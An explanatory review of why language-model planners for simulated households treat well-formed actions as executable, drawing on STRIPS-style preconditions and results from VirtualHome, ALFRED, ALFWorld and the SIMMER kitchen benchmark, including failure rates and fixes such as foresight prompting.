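# Why embodied language agents assume their actions are executable, and how failed actions break long household plans

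## Household simulators, plans and preconditions

An embodied agent is a program that acts through a body, such as a robot or a figure in a simulated home. Its planner turns an instruction such as "put the milk on the table" into a sequence of actions. Robotics researchers long wrote planners as programs that search for a plan using a hand-made description of the world. In the early 2020s they began to use large language models as planners. These models can propose a reasonable order of household steps without any training on robots, because so much human writing describes such steps.

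Language-model planners often write plans as if every sensible action would work, but a step can fail because the fridge is shut or the microwave is in use. When an action fails in the middle of a long task, the new plan can discard finished work or drift from what the person asked for. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from household simulators, which are virtual homes that execute or reject an agent's actions and update the objects accordingly.

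### From an instruction to a movement

To follow an instruction, the planner chooses a high-level action such as "take mug from table". That action names a skill, which is a routine for one kind of job, and a low-level controller carries out the skill as small movements.

In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built an agent called BUTLER with separate layers. A text model reads the goal and a description of the room and writes a command such as "go to fridge 1". A controller finds the shortest path to the fridge on a ready-made map and issues the moves and turns. An object detector turns the camera image into a sentence listing the things in view.

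Any of these layers can fail, and the same experiment measured how much the lower ones reduced task completion. In a text-only version of the rooms, the agent trained on all task types completed 40% of tasks in rooms it knew. In the 3D version it completed 19%. With a perfect detector and a perfect controller, the figure rose to 37%, so almost all of the loss came from seeing and moving. In new rooms the three figures were 35%, 10% and 26%. Judging a planner by its results in 3D therefore requires knowing how well the layers beneath it worked.

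### Four simulators

In *VirtualHome*, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) began by asking crowd workers to write everyday activities as programs for a robot, with steps such as "[SwitchOn] ⟨television⟩ (1)", where the number identifies a particular television. They gathered 2,821 programs averaging 11.6 steps, then built a simulator with six furnished homes in which a figure could perform the 12 most frequent actions. Raters who checked 100 of the programs found 64% complete, 28% missing a minor step and 8% missing a crucial one, such as filling a glass before drinking from it. Before running a program, the original simulator added any object the home lacked, so programs did not fail because an object was missing. By the time Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) used VirtualHome to test plans from GPT-3 in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, the simulator offered 42 actions and seven homes.

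AI2-THOR is a 3D engine with a first-person camera. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) describes a version with 120 rooms and 102 categories of objects that an agent can act on. To act on an object, the agent has to be close to it (within 1.5 metres by default), have it in view and have a clear path to it, so an agent can see a sponge behind a glass shower door but can't reach it.

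*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) is a set of tasks that run on AI2-THOR. It pairs 8,055 demonstrations, averaging 50 steps each, with 25,743 English descriptions. The seven task types include heating, cooling or cleaning an object and then putting it somewhere. The agent has 13 low-level actions, and to pick something up it must mark the object's pixels in the camera image. Some mistakes are permanent, such as slicing the only apple in the kitchen when the task needs a whole one.

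ALFWorld turns six of the seven ALFRED task types into text games, dropping slicing and portable containers, and also keeps the 3D rooms. The agent types commands such as "open fridge 1" and reads a sentence in reply. A language model can play the text games without image input, which probably explains much of ALFWorld's popularity.

Researchers still use VirtualHome, ALFWorld and ALFRED. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues test on VirtualHome and ALFWorld in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), and *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives a language model ten ALFWorld skills to choose from. *AgentSpec* (2026) uses a much smaller version of ALFRED, with one task of each of the seven types and a limit of 200 steps. With so few tasks, one lucky run can change the success rate by about 14 percentage points.

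### States, preconditions and effects

In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson devised the standard way to describe what an action needs and what it changes, for a planner called STRIPS. In 1998, Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced a common notation for these descriptions, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). ALFRED's demonstrations come from a planner that reads PDDL, and the text games in ALFWorld run on PDDL rules.

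A state $s$ is a set of facts, and any fact outside the set counts as false. An action $a$ has preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, the facts that must hold for it to work. It also has effects, which come in two sets: the facts it makes true, $\mathrm{add}(a)$, and the facts it makes false, $\mathrm{del}(a)$. The action is executable in $s$ exactly when

$$\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s,$$

and the state after it is

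$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

A goal is also a set of facts. A plan succeeds if each action is executable in the state left by the previous one, and the final state contains all the facts in the goal.

Take "put the milk on the table". The agent starts at the door with a free hand, and the milk is in a closed fridge:

$s_0$ = {at(agent, door), closed(fridge), in(milk, fridge), free(hand)}

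The goal is {on(milk, table)}, and five actions reach it.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Facts removed | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to fridge | at(agent, door) | at(agent, door) | at(agent, fridge) |
| 2 | open fridge | at(agent, fridge), closed(fridge) | closed(fridge) | open(fridge) |
| 3 | take milk from fridge | at(agent, fridge), open(fridge), in(milk, fridge), free(hand) | in(milk, fridge), free(hand) | holding(milk) |
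| 4 | go to table | at(agent, fridge) | at(agent, fridge) | at(agent, table) |
| 5 | put milk on table | at(agent, table), holding(milk) | holding(milk) | on(milk, table), free(hand) |

Without step 2, the agent walks to the fridge, and the state is {at(agent, fridge), closed(fridge), in(milk, fridge), free(hand)}. The next action, "take milk from fridge", requires four facts. Three hold but open(fridge) does not, so the plan fails at its second action.

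When a plan omits opening the fridge and the agent fails to grab the milk, *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024), a benchmark of language models as household planners, may end the run and record a "missing step". If the agent continues instead, it can walk to the table but then fails at "put milk on table", because holding(milk) never became true. This second error is misleading because it points to the agent's empty hand, when the cause is the closed fridge. An extra step can also break a plan. If the agent opens the fridge twice, the second attempt fails because closed(fridge) is no longer true.

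The table is a simplification. AI2-THOR's *object state changes* page warns that opening fails if the door hits something on the way, and the door then returns to where it was. According to AI2-THOR's *interactive physics* page, picking up fails if something obstructs the agent's hand, and putting down can fail because the object does not fit. A child lock or a person leaning on the door can also prevent it from opening. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used the example of a rowboat, which needs oars, rowlocks, a fit between the two, and always one more condition that nobody has mentioned yet. Planning researchers call this the qualification problem, and because of it an action can be executable according to the written rules and still fail in the home.

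A second weak point of precondition checks is that they depend on an accurate description of the home's current state. The planner behind ALFRED's demonstrations had access to every fact about the room, while an agent under test sees only what its camera shows. Albinhassan and colleagues guarantee that their plans are executable only if the rules describe the home correctly and the agent has identified the right objects.

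An object's affordances, the things it allows an agent to do with it, are also distinct from its current state. AI2-THOR gives each object a fixed label, "openable", and a separate flag, "isOpen", that changes as the agent acts. A fridge is always openable, but whether the agent can open it at a given moment depends on the current state.

### What the agent learns from a refusal

When an agent in AI2-THOR reaches for an object behind a closed fridge door, the simulator returns a record with a success flag set to false and a message about the cause. According to AI2-THOR's *environment state* page, a failed action leaves the home unchanged. It also raises no exception, so a program that never reads the flag will continue as if the agent were holding the object. ALFRED, which runs on the same engine, ends an episode after more than ten failed actions or more than 1,000 steps. Failed actions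 include bumping into a wall and trying to pick up a countertop.

VirtualHome's symbolic version represents the home as a graph of objects and relations. It checks a program step by step, stops at the first unmet precondition and returns a message describing it.

ALFWorld gives agents the least help with failed actions. It returns "Nothing happens" whether the agent misspelled an object, tried to use a closed fridge or took an action that changed nothing. Shridhar and colleagues found that BUTLER tended to repeat failed commands, so they had it generate several alternatives and try up to five in order until one worked. They report that this guessing helped in most cases. AI2-THOR's error messages may be part of the reason a planner recovers well there. In ALFWorld, the same planner would have to work out the cause of a failure itself.

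### Well-formed, listed, executable, useful

Papers on language-model planners tend to run together four properties of an action.

An action is well-formed, or "linguistically valid" in some papers, if it reads as a sensible command. Huang and colleagues give the example "microwave the chocolate milk", which is well-formed but which VirtualHome cannot run because it recognises neither the verb nor the object. An action is listed if it is well-formed and its verb and object are in the simulator's vocabulary, whatever the current state. "Take milk from fridge" is listed in any simulator that has those words, whether the fridge door is open or shut, but it is executable only when all its preconditions hold.

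Every executable action is listed, and every listed action is well-formed. Usefulness for the goal is separate from these properties. Huang and colleagues point out that a program that makes the agent wander about the house is highly executable and mostly wrong. In the faulty plan above, "take milk from fridge" is the right action at a moment when the agent cannot do it. Deleting refused actions is therefore a poor way to mend a plan, because it can remove steps the goal requires.

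The vocabulary in the literature does not line up with these distinctions, and "admissible" is the worst offender.

| Word | Where it appears | What it means there |
|---|---|---|
| admissible | Huang and colleagues | listed, in any state |
| admissible | the interface of TextWorld, the engine under ALFWorld | executable in the current state |
| valid | Shridhar and colleagues, on ALFWorld | executable |
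| applicable | Albinhassan and colleagues | executable |
| executability | Huang and colleagues | the whole plan uses listed actions and breaks no precondition |
| grammar error, runtime error | Li and colleagues | an unparseable or unlisted action; a listed action that fails when run |

A claim that a planner "chooses only among admissible actions" can be strong or weak. The quickest way to tell is to check whether the method recomputes the set of admissible actions after every step. If the set stays the same throughout the task, it is only a vocabulary of actions, and the planner can still choose one that fails because the fridge is closed.

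### Open and closed loops

In open-loop planning, the planner writes the whole plan and the agent executes it without feedback. A closed-loop planner sees the result of each step before it chooses the next. If the plan omits opening the fridge, the open-loop agent arrives at the table empty-handed, while the closed-loop planner can notice the failed action and have the agent open the door.

A single system can combine closed-loop and open-loop control. BUTLER picks each text command after reading the result of the last, but its controller then drives the whole route to a destination, such as the fridge, without checking along the way. The agent that Albinhassan and colleagues built first explores the home, acting and observing in turn, then writes an open-loop plan from the facts it has collected. The plan works as long as those facts are right and nothing in the home changes on its own.

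Huang and colleagues allowed their language models one plan per task, arguing that repeated trial and error would amount to probing the simulator for privileged knowledge. A closed-loop planner probes the simulator by design, through feedback on its actions. This complicates comparisons with open-loop planners, because some of the closed-loop planner's advantage comes from having more information.

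### Success rate and goal-condition success

Most results use two scores. The success rate is the share of tasks for which every required end condition is true when the episode stops. Goal-condition success is the share of those end conditions that are true, so an agent gets partial credit for an unfinished task.

In ALFRED, the task "put a hot potato slice on the counter" has four goal conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the slice on the counter is the hot one. An agent that slices the potato and carries a cold slice to the counter meets two of the four, so it scores 50% on goal conditions and zero on success. ALFRED averages the goal-condition score over episodes. Tasks have only 2.55 conditions on average, so a single condition usually makes up a large share of an episode's score.

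Partial-credit scores should be compared with a baseline. In familiar test rooms, the strongest of ALFRED's original models reached 9.4% goal-condition success, which gives partial credit, and 4.0% full success. People, tested in unfamiliar rooms, reached 94.5% and 91.0%. In unfamiliar rooms the model scored 7.0% on goal conditions, and a version that never saw the instruction scored 6.6%. An agent can earn a few points just by handling common objects in common ways.

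ALFRED also reports both scores weighted by path length. With $L^*$ the number of actions in the demonstration and $\hat{L}$ the number the agent took, a score $s$ becomes

$$p_s = s \times \frac{L^*}{\max(L^*, \hat{L})},$$

so an agent that takes twice as long as the demonstration gets half credit. The weighting penalises wasted steps of every kind, refused actions among them, but it does not say which steps the simulator refused.

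A plan can fail its task even when every action executes. If closed(fridge) is added to the milk task's goal, every action in the five-step plan still executes, but the plan leaves the fridge open. Because the milk is on the table, the goal-condition score is 50%, but success is zero. An error like this, which breaks no precondition and triggers no message but spoils the result, is a latent failure.

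## Why planners treat a well-formed action as executable

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism most bluntly in *ADAPT*, writing that conventional planning systems "typically assume that actions are executable whenever they are linguistically valid". The sentence opens their method section without a citation, and none of their experiments tests it. They built a set of household tasks in which objects such as microwaves can be temporarily out of use, and they show that several earlier agents score badly when an object is unavailable. That fits the claim, but it would also fit an agent that checks the microwave and can't recognise on camera that it is in use.

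Programmers don't explicitly code the assumption that every action will work, so it has to be inferred from the planner's behavior. One workable test is to keep the instruction the same, change the state of the home, and see whether the planner's choice of action can change. If it can't, the planner treats the action as executable whatever the state.

Such a planner is bound to fail somewhere. The milk task could be set in two homes that differ only in whether the fridge is open. The agent can open only a closed fridge, close only an open one, and take milk only from an open one. A plan that starts by taking the milk fails if the fridge is closed, as does one that starts with "close fridge". A plan that starts with "open fridge" fails if it is already open. No fixed plan works in both homes, however much the planner knows about kitchens. In practice, a needless "open" does less harm than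 a missing one, because many simulators let the agent carry on after a failed action.

### Choosing the most probable plan

Huang and colleagues built the best-known planner of this kind. They used GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI models far weaker than current ones, so their scores are outdated. Their procedure is still the clearest example of how a planner leaves out the state of the environment.

The prompt holds one worked example, a task with its plan, followed by the name of the new task. The language model continues the text. Because it samples words at random, the researchers draw several continuations and keep the one with the highest mean log-probability. For a continuation of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the score $P_\theta$ is

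$$\frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_n}{n},$$

where $q_k$ is the probability that the model gives to token number $k$ after all the text before it. They take the mean because every extra token adds a negative number, so a plain sum would favour short plans. The score measures how typical the plan is as a piece of writing.

The winning plan is in free English, which VirtualHome can't run. Huang and colleagues therefore listed every step the simulator accepts, 47,522 in all, and used a second model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. For a phrase $\hat a$ from the plan, they pick the listed action $a$ whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the phrase's:

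$$C(\hat a, a) = \frac{f(\hat a)\cdot f(a)}{\lVert f(\hat a)\rVert\,\lVert f(a)\rVert}.$$

In one of their examples, "squeeze out a glob of lotion" becomes "pour lotion into right hand".

Translating a finished plan line by line goes wrong when one line packs in two actions, because no single listed action covers both. So the researchers translate as they go. At each step the planning model proposes several phrases, and they choose the listed action that maximises

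$$\max_{\hat a}\,\bigl[\,C(\hat a, a) + \beta\, P_\theta(\hat a)\,\bigr],$$

with $\beta$ setting how much the phrase's own probability counts. They then append the chosen action to the prompt in place of the original phrase, and the model writes the next step after it. Planning stops when the best score falls below a threshold or when more than half of the sampled steps come out empty.

These scores are computed from the prompt, the sampled phrases and a fixed list of actions. They do not depend on the state $s$, so the ranking is the same whether the fridge is open or closed.

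The prompt includes the steps chosen so far, which indirectly provide a guess about the state of the environment. After "open fridge", for example, the model is likely to write "take milk". But the guess covers only changes that the plan itself makes, and each action is added to the prompt before the agent has tried it, so the planner continues as though the door had opened.

Huang and colleagues list among their limitations that the model gets no observation of the home and no feedback, and they compare it to the people who wrote VirtualHome's programs from imagination. They also assume that a low-level controller can carry out any listed action and that a plan involves only one object of each kind, which rules out tasks such as stacking two plates beside a cup.

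### What the jump from 18% to 79% measured

Huang and colleagues call a plan executable if the simulator can parse every step and no step breaks a precondition. To judge correctness, they asked ten human annotators whether the plan would accomplish the task.

| Who wrote the plan | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (12 billion parameters), raw text | 18% | 65% |
| Codex, translated to listed actions | 79% | 55% |
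| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), raw text | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-3, translated to listed actions | 73% | 66% |
| People, using VirtualHome's own actions | 100% | 70% |

Human readers rated GPT-3's raw plans highest, but those plans ran least often. A reader could have learned almost nothing about whether the simulator would accept a plan by judging whether it made sense.

The rise from 18% to 79% is hard to interpret because one number covers both parsing failures and broken preconditions. Removing only the translation step from the Codex version lowered executability to 31%, compared with 51% without the step that picks a worked example similar to the task and 55% without step-by-step translation. Translation can only swap a phrase for one on the list, so it probably helped largely by turning well-formed actions into listed ones. This is an inference, since the scores do not separate the two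 kinds of failure.

A planner that cannot observe the home probably reaches 79% because ordinary writing already respects ordinary preconditions. For example, people mention opening the fridge before taking things out of it. The worked example also shows a plan that runs, and most homes in the simulator are in the state one would expect. If so, the planner gets the state right by assuming the usual one. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by running the same written plans in homes with unusual starting states.

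Huang and colleagues attribute the lost correctness to the translation, which can pick a listed action that doesn't mean what the model wrote, and to the simulator's limited range of actions, which may not include everything a task needs. People's plans were limited to the same actions, which would explain why raw GPT-3, which could write anything, beat them. Neither problem explains why a fifth of Codex's translated plans still didn't run. The researchers don't break down which preconditions those plans violated.

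### What instructions leave out

According to the survey *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (2025), plans written in natural language are often infeasible because they are based on experience rather than the actual environment. That experience is mostly text that people wrote for other people, which leaves out details the reader can fill in. For example, a recipe that begins "add the milk" doesn't mention opening the fridge.

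The data collection for VirtualHome shows how often people leave out steps. Puig and colleagues first asked crowd workers to describe household activities as they would to a friend, and the descriptions averaged 22 words. One example, "Switch on the television, and watch it from the sofa", leaves out picking up the remote control and sitting down. Workers then turned the descriptions into programs. The instructions asked them to include every step that common sense would fill in, but about a third of the programs still lacked a step.

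A language model trained on such writing should pick up the same habit. The argument is plausible, and Huang and colleagues make part of it when they require a plan to contain the common-sense steps that people often miss. But no study seems to have measured whether models' plans omit the same steps as their training text. The high marks for GPT-3's plans don't settle the matter, because a human judge may fill in a missing step without noticing, as the friend would.

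### Examples in which nothing fails

A second influence is the way researchers made their data. Shridhar and colleagues discarded any ALFRED demonstration in which an action failed, for instance because the agent walked into a wall or opened a door onto itself. They then replayed the remaining demonstrations to make sure that they ran. As a result, none of the dataset's 428,322 image-action pairs contains a failed action.

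Shridhar and colleagues trained their models by imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce an expert's action at each step. A model trained this way never sees what a room looks like after a failed action or what the expert would do next. The standard remedy is to let the model act, make mistakes, and ask the expert for the right action from there. Shridhar and colleagues judged this hard to apply in ALFRED because each request would require a new symbolic plan, and no plan may exist after an irreversible mistake.

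This may be part of why agents trained on such data persist with a useless action. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that kept attempting actions it could not carry out in a microwave task and failed after 797 steps. But they don't show that the training data caused this, and the agent had other weaknesses.

Language-model planners inherit the pattern through their prompts. Kim, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Modal Grounded Planning and Efficient Replanning For Learning Embodied Agents*, draw their examples from 100 ALFRED demonstrations and show the model nine at a time. Gramopadhye and Szafir (2022), in *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models*, began with 292 VirtualHome tasks and kept the 285 whose plans ran without error. Choosing clean examples is sensible, but it means the model sees only plans in which every action worked. Adding a few failed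 actions and recoveries to the prompt might make planners more careful. This would be easy to test, but these papers don't report doing so.

The tasks may also reward planners for assuming their actions are executable. In ALFRED, the original models completed the isolated step of heating an object about 85 to 89% of the time, even in unfamiliar rooms. Shridhar and colleagues attribute this to microwaves looking similar across kitchens. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks keep objects usable throughout, so an agent is not penalized for failing to check whether the microwave is free.

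### Menus that stay the same in every state

Most planners choose from a fixed set of skills that doesn't change when the door is locked, the agent's hand is full or the appliance is running. On their project page, Huang and colleagues describe their list as all the actions "achievable by an agent". Each action is achievable in some state, but the phrase is easy to read as meaning that every action is achievable in the current state.

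*HELP* (2025) states in its introduction that a planner must understand what each action requires and what it changes, but its system still depends on a menu of available actions. The system, designed for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, splits an instruction into unambiguous sub-tasks and then turns each one into pseudocode tied to that menu. Each step is therefore on the menu, but whether it can be executed depends on how well the model has tracked the state of the room.

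### Plans written in one pass

An open-loop planner has to guess the outcome of every step. In one of the ALFWorld set-ups in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the researchers tell the planner that its plan is final, that another model will run each subtask in order, and that there will be no replanning. They list typical operations such as finding, picking up, putting, heating and cooling, but leave out opening, although in ALFWorld the agent has to open a closed fridge before it can take anything out. The instructions also don't mention objects' states.

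The researchers compensate for this in the executor, which acts in the room. They tell it to treat the subtask as a hint and ignore it if it doesn't match what the task needs. The planner still works as though its steps will succeed, but the executor doesn't have to follow them. Evaluations of such a system should check which part chose the action that finally ran, because a good score could come from a careful executor making up for a poor plan.

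### Adding the room to the planner's input

The obvious remedy is to give the planner information about the room, and researchers began trying this within months of Huang and colleagues' paper. Gramopadhye and Szafir kept the two-model design and added information about the objects in the home at two points.

First, Gramopadhye and Szafir used the home's current state to choose the worked example. VirtualHome represents a home as a graph that includes the current states of its objects. Among tasks with similar names, they chose the one whose graph overlapped most with the current home's. For "play video games", the closest task by name may be "play board games", but in a room with a computer, "use the computer" offers more useful steps.

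They also added three object scores to the ranking of actions, which already used the phrase's probability and its similarity to a listed action. The new scores measure how well the named object matches something present, how related it is to objects already in the plan, and how close it is to whatever the agent handled last. A penalty discourages repeating the same action on the same object. If the language model suggests a phone and there is no phone in the home, the step now scores lower. The ranking does not account for whether an object such as the fridge is open.

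Gramopadhye and Szafir raised executability from 16.4% with Huang and colleagues' method to 50.8%. They report this in their abstract as a 310% improvement, but 50.8% is 3.1 times 16.4%, an increase of 210%. Neither executability figure is comparable with the earlier 79%, because Gramopadhye and Szafir used GPT-2, a much smaller model, and counted the share of steps that ran before the plan failed.

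Their ablation shows where the gain came from:

| Version | Executability |
|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' method | 16.4% |
| with scores for matching and related objects | 43.9% |
| with the score for nearby objects as well | 46.4% |
| with example choice by similar home as well | 49.8% |

Most of the improvement came from naming objects that were present. Object states were used only in the comparison of homes in the last row, which added 3.4 points but also took into account the presence and position of objects. Gramopadhye and Szafir acknowledge that their method can't use states directly while it writes the plan. The experiment therefore provides considerable evidence about missing objects but very little about object states, such as whether a door is closed.

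In the same paper, larger models had lower executability, so a more capable model may not solve the problem by itself. Executability fell from 49.8% with GPT-2 large to 32.0% with the bigger GPT-2 XL, and from 51.4% to 27.0% in another family of models. The larger models wrote more elaborate steps, such as "grab a shampoo bottle and get in the shower", that matched no single action on the list. All of these models are tiny by present standards, and the result concerns the matching step more than planning ability. It is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that their most fluent model wrote the plans that ran least often.

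Kim and colleagues use images instead of the graph. When the agent receives an instruction, it takes a panorama of its surroundings, and the system compares the instruction and the images with its 100 stored examples to choose which ones to show the language model. Much like Chen and colleagues, they argue that earlier planners rely on linguistic common sense and neglect the state of the environment when the instruction arrives.

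Looking at the room helped Kim and colleagues' planner, but by far less than their headline comparison suggests. With GPT-4 in unfamiliar rooms, and with replanning switched off in both planners, its initial plans were accurate 67% of the time, against 30% for LLM-Planner, an earlier language-model planner. But the two planners also write plans differently, since Kim and colleagues combine the action, the object and its location into one unit. When they changed only how the examples were chosen, with GPT-3.5, using images to choose them raised full-task success from 30.2% to 32.6% in familiar rooms and from 30.4% to 31.8% in unfamiliar ones.

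In this method the images affect the plan only through the choice of examples. They are also taken at the start of the task, and a panorama can't show what is inside a closed cupboard. LLM-Planner adds a list of the objects seen so far when it replans. If the list contains "fridge", it shows that the home has one, but not whether the agent can get at the milk.

### Planners that never made the assumption

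Before language models, robot planners in the STRIPS tradition selected an action only when its preconditions held in the state they had computed, so a sensible command was not enough. The symbolic planner behind ALFRED's demonstrations also works this way. Planners began to treat well-formed actions as executable when researchers replaced the search over states with text continuation.

Some language-model systems soon restored a check on whether an action can be executed. SayCan, which Michael Ahn and colleagues presented in 2022, the same year as Huang and colleagues' planner, combines the language model's score for each skill with a learned estimate of whether the skill will succeed from where the robot is. Others restore the written rules. In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025), a human expert gives every action a name, description, preconditions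 and effects in PDDL, and an action can run only when its preconditions hold. *SAGE* (2026) describes a lighter version for plans in AI2-THOR. It also starts from a fixed list of verbs, but rules update a simulated state after every step, and a plan is valid only if each precondition holds in the state left by the earlier steps. Albinhassan and colleagues go further and block any token that would not continue an action applicable in the current symbolic state.

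Inner Monologue, a closed-loop planner also from 2022, feeds the result of each action back into the language model's prompt, so the planner stops treating an action as executable once the robot has failed at it. Until then, it may have no more information about the door than Huang and colleagues' planner had.

| Planner | What it knows of the state when it picks an action | Does the claim fit? |
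|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | nothing beyond its own earlier steps | yes |
| Gramopadhye and Szafir | which objects are present and where; their states only through the worked example | mostly |
| Kim and colleagues, initial plan | pictures from the start of the task, used to choose examples | mostly |
| Inner Monologue | results of the actions tried so far | until an action fails |
| SayCan | a learned estimate of success from the current position | no |
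| *SAGE*, Albinhassan and colleagues | a tracked symbolic state, checked against written rules | no |

Chen and colleagues make a narrower claim elsewhere in their paper that holds up better. They write that most methods for following household instructions "assume static object usability and fully specified goal conditions". A planner can check every precondition on its list and still assume static usability if the list omits whether the microwave is in use.

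## How often language models' plans break preconditions

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gave six language models a complete description of the kitchen, including every action's preconditions, so they did not have to guess at facts such as whether the fridge door was open. Every model still broke at least one precondition in most of its plans.

### A kitchen with every rule written out

SIMMER is a symbolic kitchen, a program that tracks objects and their states without graphics or physics. The researchers collected recipes from wikiHow and Instructables, had GPT-5.4 extract the actions and objects, and corrected the result by hand, ending up with 77 actions and 262 objects. GPT-5.4 also drafted most of the actions' preconditions and effects, which the researchers reviewed.

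SIMMER has 100 cooking tasks, from custard yogurt toast to red velvet cupcakes, averaging 26.6 actions and 31.5 objects. For each task, the prompt gives the location and state of every object and the preconditions and effects of every action. It also includes the rules that the agent can hold only one object at a time and must open a cupboard before taking anything out. The model then writes the whole plan in one pass. Unlike Huang and colleagues' planner, which could not know whether the fridge was open, a model tested on SIMMER has this information, so a broken precondition means that the model failed to use it.

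An executor then runs the plan step by step. If a step names an unknown action or object, the executor logs a failure and skips the step. Otherwise it checks each of the step's preconditions, logs a failure for each one that does not hold, and updates the state. After the last step, it checks the kitchen for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances that are still on.

VirtualHome stops at the first unmet precondition, but SIMMER's executor continues, so one plan can accumulate many failures, and a single action can add two. In the published pseudocode, the state update runs even after a precondition fails. Read literally, this means an agent can take milk from a closed fridge. Updating the state anyway prevents one mistake from causing a series of misleading failures, but the final inspection may then check a kitchen state that no real agent could have reached.

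### Blocked actions in most plans

Lu and colleagues use "immediate failure" for a blocked action, meaning a step that names something unknown or breaks a precondition. In March 2026, they tested three commercial models and three with downloadable weights.

| Model | Plans with a blocked action | Plans with a latent failure | Plans with no failure | Blocked actions per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
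| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 56% | 13% | 1.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 32% | 17% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 29% | 11% | 2.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 52% | 0% | 5.44 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96% | 48% | 1% | 4.88 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 46% | 1% | 4.42 |

The error rate per step is much lower than these shares suggest. If GPT-5.4's plans are about as long as the average task, it broke roughly one precondition for every fifteen actions. But an open-loop plan needs every step to work. If each action independently succeeds with probability $p$, a plan of $n$ actions runs cleanly with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.934$ and $n = 27$, that is 16%. In fact, 26% of GPT-5.4's plans ran cleanly, probably because its errors were concentrated in the harder recipes. By the same formula, about 97.5% of steps would have to work for half of the plans to run cleanly.

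The researchers ran GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort and turned off the thinking modes of Llama and Qwen, so the table shows how these models plan when they answer quickly. The models might have done better with more time to reason.

### Four kinds of blocked action

The most commonly broken preconditions concern what the agent is holding. A plan has the agent grab an egg while it is holding a bowl, or slice a lemon without first picking up the knife. Recipes may be partly responsible, since they rarely tell a human cook to put down a bowl. But the models broke the rule that the agent can hold only one object at a time even though the prompt stated it.

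Other plans get the state of objects wrong. They open a fridge that is already open, pour from an empty container, or fetch something from a place where it no longer is. Some misuse objects, for example by chopping a liquid, pouring a solid or putting food inside something that is not a container. A small share include ingredients or actions that don't exist in the kitchen.

These errors need different checks. A fixed table of objects and their properties is enough to catch a plan that pours a solid or uses an invented ingredient. Catching a plan that picks up an object with a full hand or opens an already open fridge requires tracking the state after every step.

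Lu and colleagues found a similar mix of errors in all six models, but they also found that GPT-5.4 made far fewer of these errors when a different prompt had it check the state. For the stronger models, this casts doubt on their conclusion that the errors reflect fundamental limitations of language models.

### Failures that nothing blocks

A plan can call for slicing raw chicken on a board, cooking the chicken, and then cutting salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every step is executable, but the salad is unsafe. Lu and colleagues borrow the term "latent failure" for this from safety engineering and sort the cases into three types. Most often, the model fails to track how a state such as contamination spreads by contact. Sometimes it skips a step that the recipe leaves unstated, such as washing a dirty eggshell before cracking it. It may also neglect the kitchen once the dish is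 ready, leaving the oven on or the fridge open.

Some latent failures are also irreversible, meaning that no later action can repair them. A cook who forgets the salt can add it later, but nothing removes bacteria from a salad already on the plate. Nearly all of Claude Opus 4.6's latent failures were irreversible (1.03 of 1.06 per plan), compared with about half of GPT-5.4's (0.55 of 1.11). GPT-5.4 had latent failures in more plans than any other model, but an agent could have repaired many of those failures.

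The paper's introduction and main table give the share of plans with latent failures as 29 to 56%, and its abstract gives "up to 56%", but its discussion of these results gives 29 to 52%. The 56% figure, which is for GPT-5.4, is almost certainly correct because it appears in the table.

The rates also depend on what the researchers count as a hazard. Eggs start out "dirty" in SIMMER, so a plan that cracks an unwashed egg can fail, though some cooks wouldn't consider this a hazard. Blocked actions are less open to this objection because the prompt lists the preconditions.

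### Predicting the state before each step

Lu and colleagues tried to reduce both kinds of failure with a prompt they call counterfactual foresight simulation. Before committing to a step, the model has to work out where the agent is, what it is holding, which containers are open and which appliances are on. It then checks the step's preconditions against that state and predicts what the step will change. It also looks for food hazards and, at the end of the plan, checks that everything is in a safe state. If a check fails, the model revises the step. The model does all of this by generating text, without interacting with the kitchen.

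This prompt was compared with other methods, all using GPT-5.4. ProgPrompt has the model write the plan as program code. In self-refinement, the model reviews its draft once against a checklist. ReAct, like Inner Monologue, is a closed-loop method.

| Method | Feedback from the kitchen | Blocked actions per plan | Latent failures per plan | Plans with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | no | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
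| ProgPrompt | no | 2.64 | 1.83 | 19% |
| Examples of latent failures in the prompt | no | 1.06 | 0.64 | 32% |
| Self-refinement | no | 1.22 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Foresight, state tracking only | no | 0.69 | 1.13 | not given |
| Foresight, safety checks only | no | 1.57 | 0.55 | not given |
| Full foresight prompt | no | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |
| Inner Monologue | yes | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| ReAct | yes | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |

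The foresight prompt cut blocked actions from 1.75 to 0.47 per plan, and state tracking alone produced most of that reduction. State tracking did not reduce latent failures, because knowing that the board is on the counter does not help if the model never considers what touched it. Safety checks halved latent failures but barely changed the number of blocked actions.

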